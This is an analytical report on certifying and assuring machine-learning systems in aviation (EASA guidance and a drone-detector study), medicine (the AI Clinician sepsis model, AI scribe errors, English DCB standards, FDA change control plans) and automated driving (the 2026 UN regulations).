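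*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues, 2024) applied part of an interim version to a camera system for detecting intruding drones.

| Level in the chain | What engineers define there | Example from the drone detector |
|---|---|---|
| System | Requirements and ODD | Drones 0.5 to 1 metre across, in sunny or slightly cloudy weather |
| ML constituent | Its share of the requirements and its own ODD | Size, position and brightness as they appear in an image |
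| Data | Requirements on the examples, and the data sets | Drones spread evenly across the picture |
| ML model | The trained network | A modified version of YOLOv3, an object detector |
| Model description | The network's layers, operations and weights | A text file of layers and a binary file of weights |
| Software and hardware items | The code and the processor | Code for an Nvidia graphics processor |

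The network learns its task from data, so the data specify much of what low-level requirements used to specify. A set of images with no drones near the edge of the picture is therefore like a specification with a missing requirement. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, likewise told Asian and Pacific authorities that a model's behaviour is inseparable from its data and learning process.

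Ordinary tracing works again below the level of the model description. Programmers can trace their code to the description under DO-178C, and hardware engineers can do the same under the equivalent standard, DO-254. But this shows only that the code implements a particular network. Evidence that it is the right network has to come from the data and the tests. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers have to compare the installed network with the trained one after integration, because checking software and hardware items separately cannot confirm that the two networks match.

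The standard's first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It goes no higher than Level C, so engineers cannot use it for a constituent that the hazard assessment puts at Level A or B. It also leaves out information security and human factors.

### A drone detector, from scenarios to pixels

Belcaid and colleagues applied aviation's methods to their ground-based drone detector because they wanted high reliability. Nobody had certified the detector, although the study's title suggests otherwise. Its radar scans out to 5 kilometres but is poor at classifying small objects, so a camera confirms whether an object is a drone.

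The system must detect objects at least half a metre across from up to 800 metres away. Belcaid and colleagues divide this area into three zones. In the farthest zone, detection performance must be above 80% and detection must take less than 50 milliseconds. They keep the system's exact requirements confidential.

The team derived the system's ODD from scenarios supplied by experts. In one, a half-metre drone approaches at one metre a second from 450 metres away, on a clear winter afternoon with the sun in view and low buildings behind the drone. The ODD's limits include two types of drone, three types of area, hours from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., and light from sunny to slightly cloudy. The limits on hours and light conflict on European winter evenings, when it is dark long before 10 p.m., so the ODD needs a rule that connects them.

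Distant aeroplanes and helicopters can look like drones. Belcaid and colleagues treat them as rare exceptions and suggest keeping them rare by forbidding installation near airports, though they do not say who would enforce this. The rule turns a weakness of the model into an organisation-level requirement for whoever installs the system.

The constituent's ODD restates these conditions in terms of images. Drones must be equally likely to appear anywhere in the picture, because the team did not want to rely on the radar to point the camera accurately. But in the original data, 70% of the objects were in a narrow area at the centre. A network trained on those images might have become biased towards the centre and missed a drone entering from the side.

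To correct this, the team surrounded each image with background images and cropped a random window that still contained the drone. They also made mosaics from four smaller images, with slight changes in brightness and geometry. The final data set was more than three times the size of the original, with drones spread evenly. Tracing from the ODD to the data exposed a fault that a test set with the same bias would have hidden.

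The check on object size is less convincing. The constituent's ODD says that 95% of objects measure between 20 and 100 "px²", which normally means square pixels. But the team checked that almost 95% of the boxes around objects were smaller than 100 by 100 pixels, or 10,000 square pixels. They probably meant the length of a side in both places. If so, the data roughly fit, but someone who read the ODD literally would collect images in which the drones appear much smaller.

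They also split the data into training, validation and test sets after making the extra images, so two versions of one original could end up in different sets. The test would then partly measure how well the network had memorised its training images. Keeping all versions of an original in the same set would prevent this, but the team does not report doing so.

### The detector's requirements and code

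The ML constituent must classify objects with at least 90% accuracy in the two nearer zones and 80% in the farthest. Its false-alarm rate must be below 20%, but Belcaid and colleagues do not say whether that is a share of images or of alarms. At 20 images a second, a 20% rate per image would mean four false alarms a second.

Another requirement sets a "non missed UAV rate" (UAV means drone) of less than 20%. Taken literally, this requires the detector to miss more than 80% of drones. The team surely meant the opposite, but the system-level version is also confused, because it limits missed drones in order to prevent false alarms.

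The team tried two kinds of network with similar accuracy and rejected one because it was too slow. Shrinking the camera's image to fit the other network would have lost detail on small drones, so they cut the image into overlapping tiles. The network processes three tiles for the nearer zones and eight for the farthest.

The team first produced C code for an ordinary processor. It closely resembled the network's description, which made tracing easier, and behaved much like the trained network in tests, but it was too slow. Code for a graphics processor was much faster but relied on a closed-source Nvidia library, so the team wrote its own routine for the main calculation, matrix multiplication. This routine was slower than Nvidia's but, they report, fast enough. They can now trace from the network's description through the source code, but not into Nvidia's drivers.

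Belcaid and colleagues report that both tiling schemes meet the 50-millisecond limit, but it is unclear how. They give a processing time of 20 milliseconds per tile, or 15 at reduced numerical precision, and found no gain from processing tiles in batches. Eight tiles in succession would take 120 milliseconds even at the faster speed. The schemes could still meet the limit if it applies to each tile or if the 15 milliseconds cover the whole image.

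| Step | What the team checked | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| System ODD | Used experts' scenarios | Whether the limits are consistent |
| Data | Compared the data with the constituent's ODD | Whether the test images are independent |
| Model | Compared the accuracy and speed of two networks | Accuracy, false-alarm and miss rates, which it does not publish |
| Code | Compared the C version's behaviour with the trained network; measured speed on the target hardware | Whether reduced precision changes what the detector finds |
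| Whole system | Nothing yet | Radar and camera together, monitoring and backup |

### EASA's W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V that runs down from requirements to code and up through the matching tests. For machine learning, EASA turns this into a W. The first V runs down from requirements to data and training, then up to tests of the trained model. The second runs down as engineers convert the model into code for the aircraft, then up through tests of that code, the constituent and the system.

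The most detailed public account is Concept Paper Issue 2, which EASA published in March 2024 as guidance for applicants. It numbers its objectives by subject, with DA for development assurance, DM for data, LM for learning and IMP for implementation.

| Objectives | What the applicant has to do |
|---|---|
| DA-02, DA-03 | Record the constituent's requirements and trace its ODD to the system's operating conditions |
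| DA-04 | Set requirements on the data, including their origin, labels, accuracy and coverage |
| DA-07 | Validate the requirements |
| DA-08, DA-09 | Send new requirements that arise during development back to the system and safety teams |
| DM-06, DM-07 | Keep training, validation and test data separate, and verify them |
| LM-04, LM-14 | Put a limit on how much worse the model may do on new data, and test that limit |
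| LM-09, LM-12, LM-13 | Test the trained model's performance, stability and robustness |
| LM-15 | Write the model description |
| IMP-06, IMP-08 | Show that conversion has not harmed the model, and repeat the performance test |
| DM-08, LM-16, IMP-12 | Check that the verification itself is complete |

Several of these objectives address problems in the drone study. Experts validating requirements under DA-07 should notice a rule that, as worded, requires a detector to miss most drones. Under DA-08, the ban on sites near airports would go to the people assessing the whole system's safety. Under DM-07, EASA also expects applicants to trace each data set through every intermediate version back to its source, and to be able to reproduce each operation.

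LM-04 is among the hardest to meet. It concerns the generalisation gap, G, the difference between a model's error in development and its error in service. One bound that EASA gives is

G < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

Here N is the number of training examples, d measures the complexity of the type of model, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. If d is one million, N is ten million and δ is 1%, the bound is about 0.55. The error in service could then be 55 percentage points higher than in training, so the bound is useless as a guarantee. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks.

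It suggests using a large test set instead, because bounds from testing need not depend on the model's complexity. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 10,000 test images the true error would be at most about 1.5 percentage points above the measured error, with the same 1% risk. This holds only if the images are independent and come from the same conditions as in service, so the guarantee depends on the data requirements. Altered copies of one photograph, for example, are not independent.

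### What EASA asks of organisations

Concept Paper Issue 2 also has eight provisions for organisations:

- ORG-01: adapt the organisation's processes to AI.
- ORG-02: keep assessing information security risks, such as someone tampering with the training data.
- ORG-03: use data and incidents from service to reassess safety continuously.
- ORG-04: keep assessing ethical questions, with a review board.
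- ORG-05: adapt risk management, and let suppliers, users and others report problems.
- ORG-06: make safety-related AI systems open to internal and external audit.
- ORG-07: adapt training for everyone who works with the system.
- ORG-08: ensure that users' licences and certificates take account of AI.

ORG-03 has the clearest link to the model. Objective EXP-09 covers recording data while the system operates, and the organisation must use those records to look for declining performance and fix any problems it finds. For the drone detector, this could mean checking whether the drones it encounters still match the sizes and types in its ODD. ORG-03 also depends on the system's design, because the organisation cannot carry it out unless engineers have built the system to record the right data.

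A company that already holds EASA's approval to design aircraft may also have to change its approved procedures. EASA expects it to apply for that change before applying to certify the product. Uber's test programme, by contrast, put cars on public roads before it had a formal safety plan.

### The rules in December 2026

ED-324 is late. In 2024 Belcaid and colleagues expected a first public version in the second quarter of 2025. By August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026 and was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot. In December 2026 the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027, so the first users may have to work without them for some months.

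The delay matters to EASA, which wanted the standard in time for its own rulemaking. EASA published the first part of that rulemaking, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The terms of reference start from Concept Paper Issue 2, so the main change is in legal status and reach rather than the basic method. Until now, EASA has applied the objectives to individual projects through special conditions and similar documents. It now proposes a set of detailed specifications, partly in response to the EU AI Act.

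The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the biggest change is a common framework for trustworthy AI across all aviation sectors. The ethics objectives are also changing. Waller's slides in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* list these objectives and provisions ORG-04 and ORG-07 beside the Act's articles on risk management, data, transparency and human oversight. The slides also move over-reliance on AI to human factors.

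*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a second proposal, which is meant to adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation, had not yet appeared in September 2026. Comments on the first proposal had closed in March, but EASA had not yet published its responses. EASA (2026) has also proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may operate with no person present. Comments on that draft closed in August.

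### Is tracing to data enough?

Tracing to data is weaker than tracing to code in at least one important way. An engineer can follow a fault in conventional software to a line of code and from there to a requirement, but when the detector misses a drone, the engineer cannot follow the mistake to a particular weight, or usually to a particular image. Training twice on the same data can produce different networks, because the starting weights are random. The data record shows only what the developers intended the network to learn, so they have to test the network to find out what it learned.

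Tracing to code also had limits, since it could not reveal a false assumption about the world, such as the one van Lamsweerde suspects behind the Airbus accident at Warsaw. It was particularly good at finding behaviour that nobody had asked for. EASA's substitute is to look for such behaviour directly, with inputs from outside the ODD, inputs designed to fool the model, and tests that cover every pair of ODD parameters.

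SMIRK is a reason to be cautious about the last of these, because its whole-car tests covered every pair of values but missed the problem with the construction worker.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) worries instead that ED-324 puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished product. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA expects applicants to set requirements for properties such as the model's expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and then to show that the deployed system meets them. The drone study supports the FAA's view. Belcaid and colleagues document their ODD, data and code in detail but give no detection results, so readers cannot tell whether the detector works.

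Sherifi describes another approach, in which conventional software monitors a model's inputs and outputs and switches to a backup when something looks unsafe. Engineers can trace the monitor and the backup line by line under DO-178C, so part of the system keeps the older kind of assurance. EASA's objectives SRM-01 and SRM-02 allow such protection to make up for gaps in learning assurance and explainability, but not for gaps in the safety assessment.

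This works best when a simple program can recognise a bad answer. For example, a program can easily reject a recommended altitude that the aircraft cannot reach, but it cannot easily tell that a camera has missed a drone. Belcaid and colleagues leave monitoring to future work. They say an independent method, such as one without machine learning, remains difficult to find because the task depends on image processing.

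Regulators have so far limited how much depends on the new approach. At first, EASA will not accept any constituent with parts at Level A or B. The FAA's early test case was a Collins Aerospace function that uses a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes, which the pilot can ignore. The FAA approved a method for showing that the function complies with the rules, but the function is at Level D, where DO-178C does not require tracing to source code even for conventional software.

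## Medicine, where manufacturer and hospital each hold part of the safety case

A doctor can usually overrule medical AI, just as a pilot can ignore the altitude that the Collins software recommends. But the company that builds a medical product rarely employs the doctor who uses it, so it has to pass part of the safety argument to the hospital. England has a pair of standards for this.

The AI Clinician, a research system that recommends treatment for sepsis, is a useful starting point because its developers published a detailed account of the part of the safety argument that concerns the model.

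### Four hazards in treating sepsis

Sepsis is a severe infection that makes organs fail. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the right doses and timing are hard to judge. The AI Clinician learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. It divides a patient's stay into four-hour blocks, assigns the patient to one of 750 states in each block, and suggests a dose of fluid and of a vasopressor.

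In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied the principles of AMLAS, the method SMIRK's developers followed. Experts disagree about the best treatment for sepsis, and no simulator is good enough to explore the limits safely. The team therefore used expert opinion and earlier research to define four clearly dangerous decisions, each involving too little or too much of the two treatments.

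| Hazard | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: low blood pressure left untreated | Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 times (54%) |
| B: blood pressure pushed too high | Arterial pressure above 95 | More than 0.65 µg of vasopressor per kg a minute | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| C: patient short of fluid gets none | Arterial pressure 55 or less, venous pressure 5 or less | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
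| D: too much fluid | Arterial pressure 75 or more, venous pressure 15 or more, over 10 litres already accumulated | More than 240 ml of fluid an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

Pressures are in millimetres of mercury. Arterial pressure here is an average over the heartbeat, and venous pressure is a rough guide to how much fluid is in circulation.

Each row turns a hazard into a limit that a simple program can check. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-offs are uncertain, so they repeated the comparison over a range of blood pressures. The original AI Clinician crossed the limits less often than human clinicians for hazards A, B and D. The difference for hazard C was not statistically significant.

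The statistical test treats every decision as independent. But each patient contributes a series of four-hour blocks, and a doctor who tolerates low blood pressure at noon may well tolerate it at four o'clock. The differences are therefore less certain than the test suggests.

### Retraining with a penalty

The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning to find the actions that bring the highest total reward. The original reward depended only on whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care. Festor and colleagues added a penalty of 30 points wherever a decision in the training records crossed one of the four limits, then retrained the model. They chose this figure by trial and error.

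| Who chose the treatment | Unsafe decisions | Share of all 984,269 decision points | Compared with clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% | |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% | 7% fewer |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% | 12% fewer |

The clinicians' counts for the four hazards add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the total in this table. Such a round difference looks like an addition error, though it could also arise if some decisions fell under two hazards. If it is an error and the model's totals are right, the retrained model made 16% fewer unsafe decisions than clinicians.

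The shares look small mainly because most patients met none of the four conditions at any given time. Patients met one of the conditions roughly 158,000 times, and the retrained model recommended the unsafe decision in about 12% of those cases.

A penalty makes the model less likely to recommend an unsafe action but does not forbid it, so the model can still recommend the action if the predicted gain in survival is large enough. The hospital could instead run a conventional program that checks every recommendation against the four limits and blocks or flags any that cross them, like the monitors Sherifi describes for aircraft. The program would need only a few measurements and the proposed dose.

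A strict block could also do harm, since some patients with brain injuries need unusually high blood pressure. Doctors would need a way to override the block, and the hospital would need a rule about who may do so.

The team also did not set a maximum rate of unsafe recommendations. They compared the model with human clinicians, so the implied requirement is that it do no worse than the clinicians did. For hazard A, a model could meet that requirement and still leave half of the patients with dangerously low blood pressure untreated.

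Festor and colleagues conclude that retraining made the model safer without substantially reducing its performance. They used the recorded data to estimate the value of each treatment policy, which was 99.5 for the original model, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for clinicians. These scores are not survival rates, and the retrained model's score includes the new penalties, so it could be lower even if patients did equally well. Comparing the scores therefore cannot show whether retraining would lead to more deaths.

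### What patient records cannot establish

Hospital records contain what doctors did and what happened next, but not what would have happened if the doctor had followed the model's advice instead. Festor and colleagues therefore did not assess the outcomes of the decisions they called safe and unsafe.

The records also leave out many of the doctors' reasons for their decisions. Clinicians left low blood pressure untreated more often in patients who were otherwise less ill, perhaps deliberately. The team tried to exclude patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment, but accept that some dying patients remained in the data. Counting these decisions as mistakes makes clinicians look worse, and penalising these choices in training can teach the model to avoid them even when they may have been right.

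The evidence for retraining also has a common cause of error, because the same four definitions determined both the penalties and the final score. The totals in the table come from the training data rather than the unseen data that AMLAS requires. The patients were treated in Boston between 2001 and 2012, so a hospital elsewhere would also need to check the model against its own patients and practice.

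Finally, no doctor acted on the recommendations in this study. Doctors might follow a dangerous recommendation or reject a good one, and retrospective data cannot show how often. Festor and colleagues left hospital testing to later work and described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, found that most of the evidence on AI-guided treatment was still retrospective.

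### DCB0129 for the manufacturer, DCB0160 for the hospital

England has two standards for clinical risk in health IT. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy their products, such as hospitals and GP practices. Each standard requires the manufacturer or deployer to appoint a clinician trained in digital safety as its clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log of the risks and what it is doing about them, and summarise its safety case in a report.

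A manufacturer can use one safety case for all its customers, but every organisation that deploys the product must reassess it for its own setting (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, 2025). A product that is safe in a quiet clinic may not be safe in a crowded emergency department.

"Transferred risk control measures" connect the two safety cases. *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) uses this term for precautions that the manufacturer relies on but the hospital has to take. The manufacturer must tell the hospital about them, and the hospital must assess and implement them. In van Lamsweerde's terms, the manufacturer's expectation about users becomes a requirement on the hospital.

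Hospitals get more information under the English standards than under ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. ISO 14971 lets manufacturers keep their risk files private and disclose only the remaining risks, for example in the instructions, whereas the English standard DCB0129 requires them to share the safety case report.

The standards cover only risks to patients. They exclude software inside physical devices such as insulin pumps, and they exclude software that is itself a medical device unless it forms part of a health IT system.

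### A missing word in an AI scribe's note

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note or a letter to the patient. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that 27 scribes are in use across the health service in England. In one case, a test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The scribe left out "null", and the patient was wrongly told they had demyelination.

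The hazard logs for that product are not public. The chain below is an illustration based on the precautions in NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, with details added to fit this error.

| Step | Who is responsible | What it could contain |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | Manufacturer | The summary omits a word that reverses a finding |
| Hazard | Manufacturer | A patient or clinician acts on a diagnosis that the test did not support |
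| Design control | Manufacturer | Test how often summaries lose negatives; let users open the transcript and correct the draft |
| Transferred control | Manufacturer to hospital | A clinician reviews and approves every draft before anyone uses it |
| Local duty | Hospital | Train staff to check negatives, diagnoses and drug names, and give them time to do it |
| Evidence | Hospital | Compare a sample of approved notes with the transcripts; report errors to the manufacturer |

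The hospital's duty depends on the product's design. If the software does not keep the transcript, the clinician has to check the draft from memory. NHS England advises buyers to ask whether users can review the transcript and how long the supplier keeps each type of data. Longer storage makes audits easier but increases the privacy risk, so the hospital and supplier have to agree on a period that suits both requirements.

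DCB0129 requires manufacturers to keep managing risks after incidents, which they can do only if hospitals report those incidents. If a patient points out an error to the receptionist, for example, the receptionist may correct that one record without the manufacturer hearing about it.

### When the hospital records a duty but does not carry it out

Suppose a scribe reverses a finding in one draft in 1,000, and the manufacturer's safety case assumes clinicians will catch 95% of these errors. If they do, one approved note in 20,000 will contain a reversed finding, and a hospital that produces 5,000 notes a week will approve one such note every four weeks. If its clinicians approve drafts without reading them, it will approve five a week.

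The model and the paperwork are the same in both cases. Both hazard logs list clinician review as the control, and an auditor who followed the link between them would find nothing missing.

Clinicians who read the drafts may still miss many errors. A wrong note can be fluent and plausible, and hospitals buy scribes partly to save the time that careful checking takes. Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog that collected the demyelination case, also found a scribe that replaced a drug with one of a similar name. Another scribe wrote that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. Often it was patients who noticed the errors. These reports do not show how common such errors are, but in each case clinicians either did not review the note or missed the error.

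Fortune (2025) describes a similar failure with another AI tool. A clinician was supposed to review the tool's output before it entered the patient's record, but the practice appeared not to have corrected the errors first, and the record contained a false diagnosis.

Tim Cooper, clinical safety officer at the AI scribe company Heidi, argues in Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026) that the missing safeguard is training clinicians to read the output critically. Suppliers can reasonably make their customers responsible for this training, but they also have an interest in leaving customers to catch errors. Training did not prevent Uber's crash in Tempe, where operators had been trained and banned from using phones.

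Hospitals therefore need evidence that a control works. The policy at RDaSH, an NHS trust in northern England, requires the hazard log to include evidence of "effective implementation" for each control. An attendance list can show that training took place, but to test whether it worked, the hospital could plant known errors in practice drafts and count how many of them clinicians catch, or audit notes that clinicians have already approved.

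Many organisations do not have the safety cases either. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025, and 178 reported a total of 14,747 deployments of digital products. Among deployments with assurance data, 17.3% had safety cases under both standards and 70.1% had none. In the median organisation, about a quarter of deployments had both.

Oskrochi and colleagues conclude that more than 10,000 products in use lack documented assurance. They seem to have applied the 70.1% to all 14,747 deployments, although organisations supplied figures on full compliance for only 9,292. The survey also covers all digital products, not just AI, and a product without documented assurance is not necessarily unsafe. But a hospital without the manufacturer's safety case may not know which duties it has taken on.

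### The English standards in 2026

The 2018 versions of both standards are still in force. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health bodies must currently "have regard to" them. This is a weaker duty than the legal requirement to comply that Oskrochi and colleagues describe.

Parliament has since allowed standards to carry a duty to comply, through a change that took effect in July 2025. Another change in February 2026 extends that duty to IT suppliers. NHS England expects future versions of the standards to use these powers.

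A consultation on revising both standards closed on 11 September 2026, and NHS England plans to publish a response before it changes them. In 11 focus groups in 2025, participants wanted to keep the requirements mandatory but said the standards lacked provisions on AI and compliance checks were too weak. No central body monitors compliance. Suppliers certify themselves for NHS England's registry of scribe suppliers, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete.

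The standards became more important for scribes in the summer of 2026. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) confirmed that products intended only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices, as BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports. NHS England had earlier advised that AI summaries would probably make a scribe a medical device. Critics object that the decision leaves doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have not been trained to assess.

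DCB0129 and DCB0160 apply to scribes whether or not they are medical devices, so these standards are now the main safety requirements for many products. The health service's safety investigator has opened an investigation into scribes, according to Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026).

### Approving a model's future changes in advance

A safety case describes one version of a product, but manufacturers of AI products often want to retrain their models. In the United States, a manufacturer may need new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it changes a medical device. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve specified future changes together with the device, so the manufacturer can make them without applying each time.

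The current recommendations are in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them.
- The impact assessment covers their benefits and risks, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

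According to the previous edition of the FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the protocol covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. It also has to be traceable to the description of modifications. The protocol should make clear which of its parts apply to each change, according to Ropes & Gray's (2024) summary of a parallel FDA draft for all medical devices. The FDA recommends a traceability table when a plan covers several changes.

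The 2024 edition includes skin-lesion software among its example scenarios. An invented plan for such a product might contain these two rows:

| Planned change | Test in the protocol | Release step | Risk to assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on more images of dark skin | Finds more cancers on dark skin and no fewer on light skin | Give clinics the new accuracy figures | Better results for one group hide worse results for another |
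| Accept photographs from a new phone | Gives the same results on paired photographs from the old and new phones | Update the list of approved phones | The new camera changes the colours |

A change that is not in the plan, such as detecting a new disease, goes through the FDA's ordinary rules.

According to The FDA Group, the impact assessment should compare the device after each separate change with the unmodified device, and discuss the combined effect of all the changes. Comparing every version with the original prevents small losses from adding up undetected. If each version were instead compared with the previous one, and allowed to find one percentage point fewer cancers, five updates could lose five points without failing a test.

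Changes can also interfere with each other. In the invented plan, the retrained model and the new phone could each pass its own test, yet the model might do badly on photographs of dark skin taken with the new phone. The traceability table would link both changes to completed tests, even though nobody had tested them together.

In February 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, which helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. It was an early example of a device authorised with a predetermined change control plan.

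These plans are agreements between the manufacturer and the FDA, but hospitals have to adapt to the changes. The FDA Group includes communication and user training among the update procedures, and the hospital has to make time for that training. In England, DCB0160 requires the deploying organisation to consider the risks of an update as well as those of the original installation.

An update can improve a model's accuracy and still leave more errors in the hospital's notes. Suppose a new version of the scribe reverses a finding in one draft in 2,000, down from one in 1,000. Its drafts are also more polished, so clinicians read them less carefully and catch 80% of the errors instead of 95%. One approved note in 10,000 is now wrong, up from one in 20,000. The manufacturer's accuracy tests would show an improvement, and the hospital would discover the increase in errors only if it audited the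 notes its clinicians had approved.

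## The 2026 UN rules for driverless vehicles

The UN's new rules for automated driving require a manufacturer to run an audited safety management system, write a safety case and report how its vehicles perform on the road. Uber had no formal safety plan when its test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe. Under the UN rules, a government authority or an assessor it designates checks the safety case. English hospitals and their software suppliers are also supposed to keep safety cases, but no central body checks that they do.

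The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the rules in Geneva on 24 June 2026. They apply to any automated driving system (ADS) that performs the whole driving task within its operational design domain (ODD). They cover both cars that drive themselves on a motorway but sometimes need a person to take over and vehicles with no driver (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Adaptive cruise control and similar aids stay under separate rules.

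### Two texts with different legal force

The World Forum adopted two texts based on the same technical content, because countries regulate vehicles in two ways. In the EU and Japan, an authority approves each type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator steps in if it finds a defect.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 |
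|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Parties include | EU, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
| Effect | Binds the countries that apply it, which accept each other's approvals | A template that each country decides whether to put into national law |
| Position in December 2026 | Draft, open to objections until the end of January 2027 | Established |

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's parties of the draft on 30 July 2026. It will be adopted, and enter into force the same day, unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months. It does not bind countries that object or that give notice that they will not apply it from that date. UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, expected the rules to take effect in about a month, which does not match the treaty notice.

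The GTR has no such waiting period, but it has no direct effect on manufacturers. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party should start the process of adopting some or all of it in national law, and explain in writing if it cannot.

Because countries accept each other's approvals, a weak assessment in one country could put poorly assessed vehicles on the roads of many others. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) records that Switzerland asked whether the rule on authorities' competence also applies to authorities that receive an approval from another country. The United Kingdom replied that it applies only to the authority that grants the approval.

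### What the manufacturer must have in place

The paragraph numbers below come from the January 2026 draft of the GTR, as cited by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the US car industry's trade association. In Regulation 185, the first number appears to be two higher, so paragraph 5.3 becomes 7.3.

| Subject | What the manufacturer does | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Sets up processes for managing safety (5.1), including risk (5.1.3) and suppliers (5.1.4.2) | Audits them (6.1) |
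| Testing | Tests in simulation (5.2.1), on tracks and on real roads (5.2.3) | Assesses whether the test environments are credible (6.2) |
| Safety case | Describes the system, its safety concept and the argument that it is safe (5.3.1 to 5.3.3); has the case independently reviewed (5.3.4) | Assesses the case (6.3) and may run its own tests (6.3.3) |
| In-service monitoring | Reports significant and critical occurrences (2.13 and Annex 4) and longer-term trends | Receives the reports |

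The safety management system starts with a written policy. Under paragraph 8.1.5.1 of Regulation 185, the authority checks that the policy covers the following, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN papers on vehicle rules:

- the system's principles and objectives
- the risks of ADS-related work over the whole life cycle
- the organisation's structure and how it governs safety
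- evidence of commitment to safety
- ways of involving staff in a culture of safety

The manufacturer must also manage safety requirements through its supply chain, which means allocating them between organisations. If a camera's range matters to the safety case, for example, the manufacturer needs to know when the supplier changes the lens. The Alliance objects that manufacturers often cannot see far down the chain, and that contracts may stop them from getting the documents they need.

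Some proposed guidance would make the system easier to satisfy on paper. A draft passage described one provision as ensuring "effective communication channels", but a July 2026 proposal would describe it only as focusing on the existence of such channels. Under a similar proposal, companies would be expected to have and maintain training plans rather than actively develop competence. An auditor can easily verify that a training plan exists, but the hospitals that use AI scribes show why this is weak evidence that staff will catch errors.

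The safety case must set out claims, arguments and evidence, much as Goal Structuring Notation does. Its main claim is that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" (3.1). The safety case must cover reasonably foreseeable situations and describe the states the vehicle can be in when the software stops driving (5.3.1.14), such as stationary in its lane or on the shoulder.

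Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, describes three kinds of monitoring report. The manufacturer promptly notifies the authority of critical occurrences, follows up with short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and periodically reports broader trends. The reporting thresholds include injuries that need medical attention and damage that requires a tow truck. The Alliance thinks these are too broad, because medical attention might mean only a bandage, and a minor sensor fault can leave an automated car undrivable and in need of a tow.

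It can take a long time to learn from injuries that a safety case is wrong, so the European Commission is also studying earlier signs. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the Commission's test of two indicators, following distance and time to collision, on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that the indicator rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. The records come from human drivers, so the indicators may work differently on software that always keeps a long gap.

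### How the parts depend on each other

An authority cannot repeat all of a manufacturer's simulations and road tests, so it has to trust most of the evidence in the safety case. The audit of the organisation gives it some reason to do so. Good test results are more credible if the company keeps test data separate from training data, records its failures and lets testers delay a release. However, the audit cannot replace evidence about the vehicle, because a well-run company can still choose the wrong test.

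Information from vehicles on the road also has to reach the manufacturer. An incident can show that an assumption in the safety case is false, and the manufacturer then has to re-examine the argument and perhaps change the process that let the mistake through. Consumer Reports values the combination because software changes after approval, and a one-time document would go out of date.

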